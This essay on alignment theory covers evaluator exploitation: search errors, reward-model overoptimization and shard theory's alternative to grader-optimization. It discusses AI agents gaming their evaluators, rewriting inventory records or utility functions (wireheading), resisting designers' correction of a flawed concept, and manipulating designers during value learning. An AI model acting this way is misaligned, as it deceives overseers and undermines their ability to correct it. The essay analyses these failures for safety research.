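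Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, wrote a program that finds the most probable of all possible translations. Adding a word always lowers a translation's probability, so the program can safely drop any partial translation that is already less probable than a complete one it has found. They used it to translate 2,169 English sentences into German and measured quality with BLEU, which scores the output from 0 to 100 by comparing it with a human translation.

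| Search | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the most probable translation |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable next word each time | 29.3 | 73.6 percent |
| Beam of ten | 30.3 | 57.7 percent |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0 percent |

The model rated an empty translation highest for 51.8 percent of the sentences, and for almost all sentences of more than 40 tokens. Beam search worked well because it missed the translations that the model rated highest. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, reports that quality peaked at a beam width of ten and that wider beams already reduced it.

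Stahlberg and Byrne tried forbidding translations shorter than a quarter of the original. Many of the highest-scoring translations were then just over the limit, so search was still exploiting the evaluator's fault. Dividing each score by the length of the translation worked much better. On the roughly half of the sentences where they could run this test, exact search reached a BLEU of 36.4, compared with 37.0 for an ordinary beam of ten. With the evaluator's main fault corrected, exact search did little damage, though it still didn't help.

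### Optimizing against a learned judge

Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall of true value in language models trained to please people. Since human ratings are expensive, they let a large *gold* reward model play the part of the human and trained smaller *proxy* reward models on its preferences. They then selected answers by the proxy's score and checked them against the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL, and a and b as constants fitted separately for each method, the gold score followed:

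best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · ln d)

Both curves rise and then fall. The researchers fitted the first using up to 1,000 answers per question and then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, which is good evidence for its shape. Larger proxies and more training data made the fall less severe. A larger language model gained less from selection than a smaller one but didn't exploit the proxy any more, which is some evidence that capability by itself doesn't worsen exploitation. But they tried only two sizes, and neither model could deliberately manipulate its judge.

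Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score, so the number of nats that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. Penalizing KL during reinforcement learning didn't improve the gold score at a given KL. It had the same effect as stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

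How much selection a judge can support depends partly on how many comparisons it was trained on. If that number is M, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of ln M or of the KL, whichever is smaller. The formula fitted well in their experiments, which used judges of several sizes, up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 answers per question. By this rule, a developer should let the KL grow only as fast as ln M. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the achievable gain by only about 40 percent, so collecting more human judgments is a slow way to make wide search safe.

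### Searching one step at a time

In the reward-model experiments, the evaluator scored only complete answers. Many programs that help language models reason use a *verifier*, a trained model that scores unfinished solutions, and drop those with low scores before continuing. This is closer to planning, since a program that drops every promising unfinished solution can't recover.

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared verifier-guided search with sampling complete solutions. A problem counted as solved if at least one final solution was correct. The figures below are for one of the paper's models, with a verifier that estimates whether a partial solution will lead to the right answer.

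| Competition problems | Search's lead with 1 solution | Search's lead with 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Level 4 | 17.7 points | −19.3 points |
| Level 5, the hardest | 7.0 points | −23.9 points |
| Level 5, after training only on easier levels | 1.2 points | −32.8 points |

So the verifier helped least where the problems were hardest and least familiar. In 77 to 89 percent of the searches that failed, the program had found and then discarded a partial solution that could still have succeeded. The measure favors plain sampling, though, because it doesn't require anyone to pick out the correct solution from the 32, which someone would have to do on an unsolved problem.

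Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, held the search fixed and changed the scorer. When three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters rated steps by how predictable the text was, widening the beam from one to four left one model's accuracy unchanged and lowered the others' by 3.9 and 5.4 points. With a verifier trained to judge reasoning steps, the same change raised all three, by 3.4 to 8.9 points. The paper derives a largest useful number of candidates:

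n = 1 + e^(Δ²/2σ²)

Here Δ is how much better a correct step is than a wrong one, and σ is the standard deviation of the scorer's errors. The limit is about 8 candidates if Δ is twice σ, and about 3,000 if it is four times σ. The formula is pessimistic because it assumes that exactly one candidate is correct, however many there are, so a wider search adds only wrong ones. If the errors are independent and normal with equal variance, as the formula assumes, picking the top-scoring candidate can't be worse on average than picking at random. The losses with the first scorer therefore suggest systematic errors, such as scoring fluent but wrong steps too highly.

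The quality of the proposals affects how often a verifier's errors matter. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) shows mathematically that the risk of following a dead end depends on how many of the candidates can still succeed. Suppose viable steps are 2 points better than dead ends and each score has a standard normal error. If one of sixteen candidates is viable, a dead end gets the top score 41 percent of the time. If eight are viable, this happens about 1 percent of the time. To reduce the risk, Joo and Klabjan keep partial solutions that score well but differ from one another, so that one error is less likely to eliminate every good option. This improved results by 17 to 35 percent on average without retraining.

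A stricter check also makes extra candidates more useful. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) reports training a model on its own programs, screened by either a strict or a lenient check. The strict check's advantage grew from 2.1 to 3.4 percentage points when candidates per problem rose from 8 to 32.

Heavy search doesn't always find the expected exploit. In *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (2026), researchers expected agents to improve their scores by making fewer claims. Search never found this strategy in 180 runs, even under more than a hundred times the pressure of normal use, although agents did make fewer claims when instructed to. The paper attributes this largely to the structure of the test, so the result is weak evidence that the verifier was sound.

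### A few plans from a bad source

All these limits are relative to the proposals, which is a serious objection to relying on narrow search. An agent that considers three plans may be safe or dangerous depending on what produced them. If its proposals come from a policy trained on an evaluator's scores, much of the selection has already happened. Suppose each round of training teaches a policy to imitate the best of five of its own proposals. After ten rounds, a plan can be up to 5^10, or nearly ten million, times as likely as it was at the start. Comparing three plans when the agent acts adds very little to that selection, so measuring only this last step would miss almost all of the optimization.

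As the objection says, considering only a few plans guarantees nothing by itself. Narrow search still limits the risk, because choosing among three proposed plans is at most three times as risky as following a single proposal. It helps most when the proposals come from a source that the evaluator's errors haven't influenced, such as records of what people did before anyone used the score.

Capping the search can also keep an agent from finding a solution, especially on novel problems. Suppose one proposal in a thousand solves the problem, one in a million is misleading, and misleading plans always score higher than solutions. An agent that compares 3,000 plans has a 95 percent chance of finding a solution and only a 0.3 percent chance of being misled. On a less familiar problem, solutions might be as rare as misleading plans, at one in a million each. An agent that compares 3 million plans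 will then probably find both kinds and choose a misleading one. Its chance of choosing a solution is never more than 25 percent, however many plans it compares. That chance peaks at about 700,000 plans, where the agent is misled half the time. A quantilizer set to exactly the top two in a million would choose a solution half the time, but its designers would have to know how rare both kinds of plan were.

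Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a related conclusion about agents that pursue a fixed, flawed objective defined by outcomes. Under their conditions, random behavior is safe, full optimization leads to catastrophe, and limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces something valuable. That amount is hard to find. In the example above, it depends on how common solutions are compared with misleading plans. Narrowing the search can't change that ratio, which improves only with a better source of proposals or an evaluator with fewer gross errors.

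## Can values shape which plans arise instead of grading finished ones?

Turner thinks an agent's own values can be the better source of proposals. In shard theory, which he developed with Quintin Pope, a person's values are many separate learned influences on decisions, called *value shards*. Each shard is active in some situations, where it makes certain thoughts and actions more or less likely. Values therefore affect which plans an agent thinks of as well as which it accepts. Turner argues that such values don't have to be right about every possible plan.

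### The candy shard

Turner's main example is a person who values candy. Her candy shard consists of a few thousand small rules, built up over a lifetime of rewards. Three of them are:

- If she sees candy, she grabs it.
- If she is hungry, her sugar level is low and the plan she is forming might lead to candy, she makes getting candy a subgoal.
- If she hears the word "candy" and is slightly hungry, her mouth waters.

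She would still value candy if she lost the third rule, if the second rule needed a little less hunger, or if the third responded to "sweets" instead. But if her concept of a flower replaced her concept of candy in all the rules, she would eat flowers when hungry. Still, many different sets of rules lead to a life with plenty of candy, whereas one large error can ruin an evaluator used for argmax.

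A shard in this sense is part of a policy. It need not assign a number to every plan, so Turner calls "maximizing" a shard a type error, a programmer's term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of thing. Someone could still search for the situation that most strongly activates a person's candy shard. Turner expects this search would find something that fools the shard, even though the person really does care about candy. He claims only that a normal agent has no reason to look for a shard's exploitable errors, not that shards have none.

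### Value-child goes to school

Some readers doubted that a mind like value-child's could exist, so Turner wrote a detailed story about the boy's first day at school with his new values. He calls it speculative. It goes roughly like this:

1. Value-child's friends start talking about the video game Fortnite. He predicts that the game will stay on his mind and that he will daydream in math, his first class.
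2. Daydreaming would mean learning less, and his hard-work shard is sensitive to how much he expects to learn. This prompts him to ask, in effect, why he expects to be distracted.
3. His world model traces the problem to the conversation. Each mention of Fortnite activates his game shard, which makes further thoughts about the game more likely.
4. He also finds an outdated prediction that he will barely pay attention in class. He corrects it, because he now cares about learning, but he still expects to daydream.
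5. Staying with his friends becomes less attractive, and getting away from them becomes a subgoal. He asks one of them about a homework problem and starts walking.

The boy is aware only of feeling uncomfortable and wanting an excuse to leave. He predicts a bad result, finds its cause and removes it, much as Maria looked for a van because her boxes were in the wrong building. He never draws up several plans and ranks them. He does evaluate, since he cares how much he will learn, but he uses the evaluation to find what needs fixing. If minds work this way, premise 3 can fail even for an agent that plans with a world model. However, the boy's problem had one obvious cause and one obvious remedy. A research project may have a dozen possible causes of trouble, each with several remedies, and an agent would need some way to choose among them.

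He can also make serious mistakes. The commenter tailcalled imagined him reading some popular neuroscience and concluding that he gets distracted because nobody has operated on his brain. He asks a friend to do the surgery and dies. Turner agreed that this could happen and called it an upward error in evaluation.

### Values in unfamiliar situations

The candy shard's rules depend on context. This makes them tolerant of error in ordinary life but may make them unreliable elsewhere, which matters a great deal for novel problems. Turner credits Charles Foster with pointing out that an influence learned in one context may not be active in another where the designers want it.

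One commenter imagined value-child spending a pandemic on a tropical island with his grandmother, who bakes cakes and never disciplines him. His lessons are videos he can put off forever. No friends are talking about Fortnite, so nothing triggers most of the rules that kept him working. The commenter argued that he can still cope by making "working hard" an explicit goal, predicting what would distract him on the island and inventing rules against it. But an agent can maximize an explicit goal that applies to any plan in any situation.

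Another commenter doubted that explicit goals stop depending on shards. The two discussed a man who hates spiders and accepts a bet to sleep in a haunted house. He doesn't picture the night in detail, so his aversion isn't active when he agrees. The first commenter argued that if he had held "no spiders" as a conscious rule, he would have checked the plan and refused. The second replied that checking alone would not make him refuse. He would drop the plan only if the thought of spiders still put him off, so his refusal would still depend on the old shard.

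That reply seems right about where the motivation comes from, but the difficulty remains. To act well on the island or in the haunted house, the person still has to predict the consequences of an unfamiliar plan and test them against what he cares about. The less familiar the problem, the less his habits of thought will help him and the more he depends on that test.

### A planner that starts with nothing

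Turner wrote out his diamond-seeking agent in code, which he admits leaves a lot out. The agent starts with an empty plan and predicts its consequences, which its diamond shard rates. It then thinks of five changes to the plan and considers them in order. It accepts the first one that the shard rates higher than the current plan, then thinks of more changes. When it can't find an improvement, it carries out the plan.

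As printed, the code contains a slip. After making a changed plan, it predicts the consequences of the old one. The two ratings are then always equal, no change ever counts as an improvement, and the agent does nothing forever. Turner clearly meant it to predict the consequences of the changed plan. With that corrected, a run might look like this:

| Round | Rating to beat | Predicted diamonds for the five changed plans, in order | What the agent does |
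|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 3, 8, 1 | Accepts the third and never checks the last two |
| 2 | 3 | 2, 5, 4, 9, 3 | Accepts the second and never checks the last three |
| 3 | 5 | 4, 1, 5, 5, 2 | Finds no improvement and carries out the plan worth 5 |

The agent still generates plans and grades them. Unlike argmax, it checks only ten changed plans, is affected by the order in which they occur to it, and stops when five ideas in a row fail to help. It missed plans with predicted yields of 8 and 9 because it accepted another plan first.

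An agent that takes the first improvement it finds, and repeats this until it stops, always ends up with the highest-rated plan it has checked, because it only replaces its plan with a higher-rated one. Suppose that every changed plan is worthless and each rating contains an independent, standard normal error, while the agent knows that the empty plan is worth exactly zero. On average, the agent will check about 9.5 changed plans before it stops and overestimate the final plan by 1.46 standard deviations. If it instead picked the highest-rated of ten worthless plans, the average overestimate would be 1.54. So considering few plans protects the agent from the optimizer's curse, and the gradual method adds almost no further protection.

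Carrying out a plan can mean running another search, with a different method and starting point. For example, the agent might adopt the plan "look for a cheaper way to synthesize diamonds", which it rates by how many diamonds it expects the research to yield. The agent can therefore decide against a search before running it, which a fixed search program can't do.

### The same selection in a different place

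Suppose we remove the grading step and let the shards influence only what comes to mind. Whether this makes the agent safer depends on what the shards respond to.

Suppose an agent has three possible plans, one of which would fool its diamond shard. The second column gives the probability that it would think of each plan by habit alone. Soft grading, described earlier, multiplies each probability by e raised to the plan's rating. If the shard instead adds its rating to the logarithm of a plan's probability of coming to mind, this multiplies the probability by the same factor. The agent then chooses each plan as often as it would under soft grading, although it thinks of only one plan and never grades it.

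| Plan | Probability by habit | Rating of the plan | Probability with soft grading, or with the same ratings in the generator | Probability if the misleading plan gets −1 before the agent thinks it through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the furnace | 50 percent | 2 | 14 percent | 73 percent |
| Buy diamonds | 49.9 percent | 1 | 5 percent | 27 percent |
| Misleading plan | 0.1 percent | 10 | 81 percent | 0.007 percent |

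The last column represents Turner's view. In one version of his essay, he gives a misleading plan the largest rating a computer can store, but gives −1 to thinking that plan through. An agent that judges this thought by how many diamonds it will really lead to will have it about once in 14,000 decisions. The agent is protected because it judges the thought early and by a sounder prediction, and moving the same rating from the grader to the generator would not protect it.

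The equivalence also holds for plans that the agent builds one thought at a time. The agent reproduces soft grading exactly if it rates each first thought by the logarithm of the average of e^rating over all the plans the thought could lead to. Suppose the thought "study how I rate plans" leads to the misleading plan once in a thousand times and otherwise to plans rated 0. The thought is then rated 3.14, higher than the 2 for improving the furnace. So a generator that perfectly predicted the agent's final ratings would steer the agent towards the misleading plan.

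Two commenters had a long exchange, mainly about whether training would teach a generator to do this. They imagined "Liemonds", fakes that an agent's value function counts as diamonds and that are much easier to mass-produce. The first commenter expected any good general planner to discover them. The second expected training to strengthen the thoughts that had led to real diamonds, such as learning how they form. On this view, an agent looking for diamonds would have no particular reason to think of the different process that produces Liemonds.

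To support this, the second commenter described a program that generates 10,000 realistic pictures of faces and picks the five that a flawed face detector rates highest. He bet that all five would still show faces, because the generator rarely makes anything else. The first commenter agreed, but noted that choosing one picture in 10,000 is only about 13 bits of selection. He also doubted that a general agent's proposals would stay so close to what it had done before. If an agent trained to earn money honestly can think of opening a printing shop, it can probably also think of printing counterfeit notes.

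Nobody in the exchange ran an experiment, but the printing-shop example illustrates the main difficulty with novel problems, which is that the ability to combine familiar ideas in new ways makes both new solutions and new exploits more likely. Turner's argument requires the agent's values to make new solutions come to mind much more often than new mistakes.

### Avoiding thoughts that would mislead

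Turner relies on reflection for this. People can predict the effects of their own thinking, as when a writer decides that five more minutes on a paragraph won't improve it. In one of Turner's examples, an otherwise kind man becomes abusive whenever he stays in a particular vacation home with his wife. If he knows about the pattern while he is elsewhere, he will avoid the house and try to change.

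Turner thinks an agent that values diamonds can avoid dangerous searches in the same way. It might consider looking for plans that involve simulating a hostile superintelligence, which could convince it that the simulation produces diamonds. It predicts that if it ran this search, it would be deceived and end up with few diamonds, so it works on its furnace instead.

The argument is sound if the agent's predictions about itself are good enough. In the previous section's example, one proposal in 10,000 was a misleading plan with a true value of −10, and comparing about 200 plans worked best. Suppose a reflective agent has to estimate how often it is misled:

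| Agent's estimate of how common misleading plans are | Plans it decides to compare | Average true value of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 (correct) | about 200 | 1.7 |
| One in 100,000 | about 1,600 | 0.6 |
| One in a million | about 14,000 | −6.8 |

Reflection helps a lot when the agent's self-knowledge is roughly right, and it still works when that knowledge is off by a factor of ten. When it is off by a factor of a hundred, reflection leads the agent to choose a ruinous breadth of search. Turner claims only that an agent that somewhat understands its own decision-making can favor plans it is less likely to misjudge. That seems achievable for familiar weaknesses, such as being in a bad mood or trusting flattery. It is harder for errors the agent has never noticed, and an unfamiliar problem is likely to expose some. One critic added that if designers knew how to make an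 agent recognize misleading plans in advance, they would already be halfway to solving alignment.

One of the agent's shards may also distort another's evaluation of a plan. Turner gives the example of a shard for luxury goods that favors buying a golden laptop. The plan that comes to mind emphasizes how the purchase will stimulate the economy and so help people, which appeals to the altruism shard. In humans this is called motivated reasoning. Some of the agent's own thinking is then selecting for errors in its evaluation, which Turner hoped to avoid. He expects the problem to disappear once an agent is smart enough for its values to reach a settlement. He doesn't show that they would, and until they do, an agent with many values may have many sources of such errors.

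### Misleading by whose standard?

A different objection is that even if the agent protects its values, this may not help its designers. One commenter pointed out that the agent decides for itself what counts as a trick. Suppose its concept of a diamond is a little broader than ours, and it thinks of a way to make a trillion objects that fit its concept but not ours. The agent would see this as a wonderful new way to make diamonds, though we would call it an exploit. The commenter thought that the conflict in the grader design remained and was only hidden because Turner's description left out the programmer.

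Turner replied that having different values isn't the same as exploiting an error. If his child likes mocha and he likes latte, the child isn't searching for drinks that Turner will overrate. Turner accepted that an AI that values paperclips would choose plans that are terrible by human standards, but he blamed this on the AI taking resources and power from people who value other things, not on the optimizer's curse.

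He is right about the classification, since the agent hasn't overestimated the paperclip plan. But for the designers, a mistake in the agent's concept can be as bad as a mistake in a grader. Shah's example is "almost-value-child", who values challenging work instead of doing well at school. He enrolls in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. He isn't trying to fool anybody, and reflection would only make him better at finding hard courses.

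To avoid such outcomes, Turner proposes starting with a model that already has a concept of diamonds from its general training, then rewarding it for collecting them. He rated giving an agent the intended values as moderately hard to hard, and making grader-optimization work as much harder. Shah thought giving the agent the intended motivation was hard either way. Even if Turner is right, designers still have to get the agent's concepts and values nearly right during training.

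### When the agent gets smarter

Premise 4 suggests a last objection, which Turner attributes to an imaginary Nate Soares. Suppose designers produce an agent that values diamonds, and it keeps improving itself. Getting smarter looks a lot like considering more options, which would bring back the optimizer's curse.

Turner answers that the agent wouldn't want to become "smart" in a way that makes it deceive itself, for the same reason its designers wouldn't want this. If it can predict that a change would fill its search with misleading plans, it will expect the change to lead to fewer diamonds and reject it. His imaginary Soares replies that the AI then has to solve the alignment problem for its own successors. Turner accepts this but thinks the AI would have advantages over human designers. A commenter who defended a similar view suggested one such advantage, which is that the agent could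 deploy exact copies of itself without having to write its values down for a new kind of mind.

But exact copies are no smarter than the original, so copying alone doesn't answer the objection about growing smarter. The commenter who had placed value-child on the island also expected a mature agent to do more than protect its shards. It would study them, work out what they had been steering it towards, and combine the results into one explicit goal. The commenter compared this to a kind person whose separate wishes to cheer people up, be a good friend and never kill turn into a utilitarian theory, which then leads to well-intentioned extremism. The agent would then have an objective it could apply to every plan, and a wide search over plans could exploit any fault in that objective.

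The opposing critic thought this was rare even among philosophers, because people's existing values make them reluctant to give up everything else for a theory. He also saw no reason why someone who values time with his family would first spend years working out a formula for it. This supports Turner's picture of how a person with ordinary abilities behaves, but a much more capable agent might find the formula quickly. To decide whether to adopt it, the agent would have to predict how a mind unlike any it had observed would search, and where that mind's judgment would fail. That is itself a new, long-horizon problem, and the agent would have to judge it with the values and self-knowledge it already had.

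## Is exploiting one's own evaluator a coherent failure?

An agent that protects itself from misleading plans needs some idea of what they would mislead it about. If the agent judges plans by its own values, it isn't obvious what could make those judgments wrong. Turner and his critics disagreed about this partly because they had different mistakes in mind.

### Three diamond-makers

Suppose an AI runs a furnace and its designers want it to make diamonds. The AI adopts a new recipe because it predicts the recipe will produce a thousand diamonds, but the furnace produces a thousand lumps of graphite. The AI wanted diamonds, can see that it has none, and would reverse its decision if it could.

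Suppose instead that the agent's concept of a diamond is too broad. Shah imagines designers who reward an AI in training for thoughts about making pretty, transparent rocks, because those thoughts happen to lead to diamonds. Later the AI fills the universe with clear quartz, an outcome it predicted correctly and does not regret.

Or suppose the agent's only goal is a high number in its inventory record. It changes the entry from ten to ten million and stops making anything. Here too, it correctly predicted the result, and the result meets its goal.

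Let o be a plan's real outcome and ô the outcome the agent predicted. U is the agent's rating of an outcome, and D is the designers' rating.

| What the agent produces | Ratings | Who made a mistake | Does the agent regret it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | U(ô) high, U(o) low | The agent, by its own standard | Yes |
| Quartz | U(o) high, D(o) low | The designers, who taught it the wrong concept | No |
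| A false inventory | U(o) high, D(o) low | The designers, who taught it to want the record | No |

The quartz and inventory examples look alike when written in symbols, but Turner thinks that wanting high evaluations is a different kind of failure from wanting slightly different things. He compares two diamond fanatics, one who prefers pink stones and one who prefers white. If both became superintelligent, both would still make diamonds, whereas an AI that wants high diamond-evaluations would make none. Shah replied that what matters is the size of the discrepancy. A universe of quartz would be as useless to the designers as a false inventory.

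### Wrong compared with what?

Shah also objected to the idea that an agent's values can contain errors. He argued that if an agent can't reflect on its values, nothing inside it determines what those values should have been. Comparing them with the designers' wishes wouldn't support Turner's claim, which was that an agent built around a grader works against itself, whatever its designers think. Shah's counterexample was AIXI, which maximizes a reward signal that comes from outside. AIXI wouldn't do better by its own standards if it stopped maximizing the signal, because the signal is its only standard.

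This objection is right about the quartz and the inventory but not about the graphite. The commenter who defended Turner against Shah pointed out that a grader can have two parts, one that predicts a plan's outcome and one that scores the outcome. An agent that wants the real outcome to score well can be wrong about what will happen. This is a mistake even without a designer or a higher ideal to judge it against, and the agent has a reason to improve its predictions. An agent that wants a high final evaluation has a reason to make its predictions worse, since wrong predictions can raise the evaluation.

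Another commenter suggested comparing foresight with hindsight. For example, an investor loses a client's money and realizes that the risk was much higher than he thought. Somebody tries coffee because a friend said he would like it, but finds it disgusting. In both cases, the person's later rating shows that the earlier one was too high.

Regret is a convenient test of whether a plan was a mistake, but a plan can also change the values of the agent looking back on it. Suppose one of the furnace agent's plans would make it love graphite. Afterwards it would have plenty of graphite and wouldn't regret the plan. To call the plan a mistake, we have to judge it by the values the agent had when it chose, using the facts it learned later.

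### An evaluator that distrusts itself

Vivek Hebbar, another participant in the discussion, proposed that an agent's real goal is given by an ideal utility function, U*, which its evaluator, E, only approximates. His example of U* is *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. The agent can use E to rate the plan "search very widely and do whatever E rates highest". If E's ratings account for its own flaws, this search plan will get a low rating, because its predicted result is a plan with a high E and a low U*.

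For example, suppose the agent expects a 90% chance that the search will return a misleading plan whose true value is −10, and a 10% chance that it will return a good plan worth 3. It rates the search at 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 3 = −8.7. Yet if it ran the search and judged the winning plan without considering how it was found, it might rate that plan at 10. The two ratings don't contradict each other, because they rest on different information. But the agent has to either refuse the search beforehand or remember afterwards how it found the plan and distrust the 10.

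Hebbar's framework also explains why an agent would want a better evaluator. The agent would replace E if it judged that another evaluator came closer to U*.

The commenter Hebbar was answering found the idea tempting but didn't know what his own ideal was. He had learned about CEV from a blog, so it was unclear what he had been approximating before then, and he might also change his mind about CEV. In practice, he treated his own regrets, other people's obviously crazy behavior, and conflicts between his own ways of judging as signs of error. To improve, he looked for patterns in the mistakes, studied philosophy and talked to other people.

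Turner rejected the ideal as an account of how people work. In his view, a person is "shards all the way down, and all the way up," with no separate, sophisticated utility function that the crude shards serve. A father who distrusts his own judgment about what is good for his family does so because he already cares about them and predicts that bad judgment will hurt them.

Turner doesn't need Hebbar's ideal to handle the graphite case. A commenter on *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* made nearly the same argument as Hebbar without it: an agent that asks which search methods lead to good results will see that argmax would fool it and drop the method. The quartz case is harder for Turner. If the agent's only standard is its present concept of a diamond, it can't learn by reflecting on that standard that quartz is the wrong product. Hebbar's ideal would help only if it referred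 to what the designers meant by "diamond" and the agent cared about that.

### Bill and his diamonds

Turner uses two stories about a man called Bill to illustrate the difference between wanting diamonds and wanting evaluations, and asks whether Bill is a grader-optimizer in each.

In one story, Bill finds his workshop windows broken and his diamonds gone. He considers calling the police, then spends a few more seconds on other ideas, because acting on his first idea has lost him diamonds in the past. He decides against inventing more theories about where the diamonds went, because he expects the extra thinking to make him slightly less likely to find out in time. Bill always evaluates both his plans and his own thinking by how many diamonds he expects to end up with.

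In the other story, Bill wants only to believe that he has diamonds. As a child he would imagine going to school and also having tons of diamonds, which briefly tricked him into thinking he had found a good plan. Now he studies psychology and neuroscience to learn how to delude himself better.

Turner clearly means the second Bill to be the grader-optimizer. Shah saw nothing incoherent in this Bill, who wants a certain belief and pursues it competently. He fails only at getting diamonds, which isn't his goal. He can still make mistakes by his own standard, and will try to avoid them. For example, he might put off sticking electrodes in his brain until he had studied consciousness, in case the person who felt the triumph would no longer be him.

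Shah is right that the second Bill isn't confused, but the two Bills would still behave differently, however we define an error. Suppose each were offered a pill that would make him certain the diamonds are safe. The Bill who wants to believe they are safe would take it, while the Bill in the workshop would refuse because the pill would make him stop looking for the thief.

### Judging the future by present values

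Researchers had studied the second Bill's preference for years under the name *wireheading*, after experiments that stimulated the reward areas of animals' brains with electrodes. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) gave imaginary agents a "delusion box" that let them control their own inputs. The box undermined the agents that seek reward, those that seek a goal and those that seek correct predictions. A fourth kind, which seeks knowledge, behaved as intended. This makes sense because an agent learns nothing from inputs it has written itself.

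The philosopher Robert Nozick described a similar choice for people, whether to enter a machine that would give them any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) say that an agent seeking reward would enter the machine, while an agent with a utility function over what really happens would not.

But an agent of the second kind might change its utility function and then enter. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when it would. In their example, a very capable AI plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it rewrite its own utility function. It could give itself a function that returns 1, the highest possible value, whatever happens on the board. They compare three agents:

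- A *hedonistic* agent rates each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment.
- An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function but predicts that it will go on choosing moves as before, even if it rewrites itself.
- A *realistic* agent uses its present utility function and predicts how the rewritten agent would really play.

Suppose each move counts for 90 percent as much as the one before, so that a utility of 1 on every move adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Suppose also that the agent's normal play earns an average utility of 0.5 per move by the original function, and that after the rewrite it would play carelessly and earn 0.1. Counting from the next move, the agents value their options as follows:

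| Agent | Value of rewriting its utility function | Value of leaving it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 5 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 1 | 5 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its utility function, while the ignorant agent is indifferent and may do so by accident. The realistic agent leaves its utility function alone because it cares about chess now and foresees that changing the function would make it play badly. Everitt and colleagues prove that every change a realistic agent makes to itself is harmless as judged by its original utility function. This strengthens Hibbard's result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that at least one of the best policies for such an agent never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues also credit Orseau and Ring (2011) with discussing an equivalent way of valuing the future.

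The proof assumes that the agent knows what its self-modifications will do. It also doesn't rule out the chess agent tampering with the board program to make it report wins that never happened, because this changes only the input to the utility function. Yampolskiy (2013), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, reviewed the proposed solutions and concluded that wireheading was still an unsolved problem for self-improving agents above a certain level of capability.

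More importantly for Turner's argument, an agent can judge every plan by its present values and still judge wrongly. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. The robot planner in Wall also failed without changing its scoring rule. Turner points out that evaluation-child doesn't need to tamper with his model of his mother, because the model already overrates some plans.

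Present-utility agents also make the quartz problem worse. If the designers notice the quartz and try to correct the agent's concept, the agent will predict that the correction would lead to less quartz, and so resist it. Everitt and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of realistic agents, and remark that safety from self-modification is little consolation if the original utility function is bad.

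### An agent that knows it may have the wrong concept

Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that an agent should learn its utility function. The designers specify what counts as evidence about the right function, and the agent acts on its best estimate. Such an agent could regard its quartz as a mistake, because it is trying to satisfy a standard it only partly knows.

But uncertainty alone doesn't make the agent careful. Suppose it thinks there is a 70 percent chance that its designers want only diamonds and a 30 percent chance that any clear stone will do. It can make 100 diamonds or 1,000 pieces of quartz. The diamonds are worth 100 either way, while the quartz has an expected value of 300, so it makes quartz. If it can ask first, it will make diamonds if the designers want only diamonds and quartz otherwise, for an expected value of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 1,000 = 370. It should therefore ask if doing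 so reduces this value by less than 70.

The agent now depends on the designers' answer. If it treats whatever they say as correct, regardless of how it got them to say it, it has an incentive to persuade them to accept quartz, which would be worth 1,000. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, studies agents that manipulate the process by which they learn values. He shows how to remove the incentive to manipulate from agents that use probabilities over utility functions, as this one does, but adds that nobody yet knows how to build general agents with the features his solution needs.

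Learning from reward has a further difficulty. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* considers an agent that is given a large reward to indicate that something about the world is satisfactory. The agent may conclude that people were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this. It would then pursue the reward signal, as the furnace agent pursued its inventory, while believing it was doing what people wanted.

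### When one motive misleads another

Self-deception is puzzling if a person has only one point of view. To fool himself, Bill has to know that the diamonds are missing and also come to believe that they aren't. The puzzle is much easier to solve if different parts of him want different things. In Turner's example of the golden laptop, the luxury shard presents the purchase as a way to help the economy. It gets what it wants without fooling itself, and the altruism shard makes the mistake.

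Suppose the laptop would do nothing for other people. The altruism shard rates each argument for buying it with a standard normal error, and agrees to the purchase if the rating is above 1. An argument chosen without regard to its rating succeeds 16 percent of the time. If the luxury shard considers ten arguments with independent errors and presents the one the altruism shard would rate highest, it succeeds 82 percent of the time. The altruism shard receives only that argument, so to it the search appears to have covered just one.

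Exploitation is coherent here because the part that selects the argument and the part that judges it have different standards. Turner accepted something similar in his exchange with Shah about an agent with a diamond shard and a second shard that aims to make the diamond shard strongly active. The second shard might well propose studying the diamond shard for weaknesses. Turner said that it would be tricking another part of the agent, not itself. This arrangement has the same structure as the actor and grader, except that training could produce it without anyone designing it.

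In the laptop example, the luxury shard favors getting a laptop but needs the altruism shard's approval. Neither shard has to value high ratings for their own sake. So an agent can exploit its own evaluator without being a grader-optimizer, as long as one of its motives needs another's approval.

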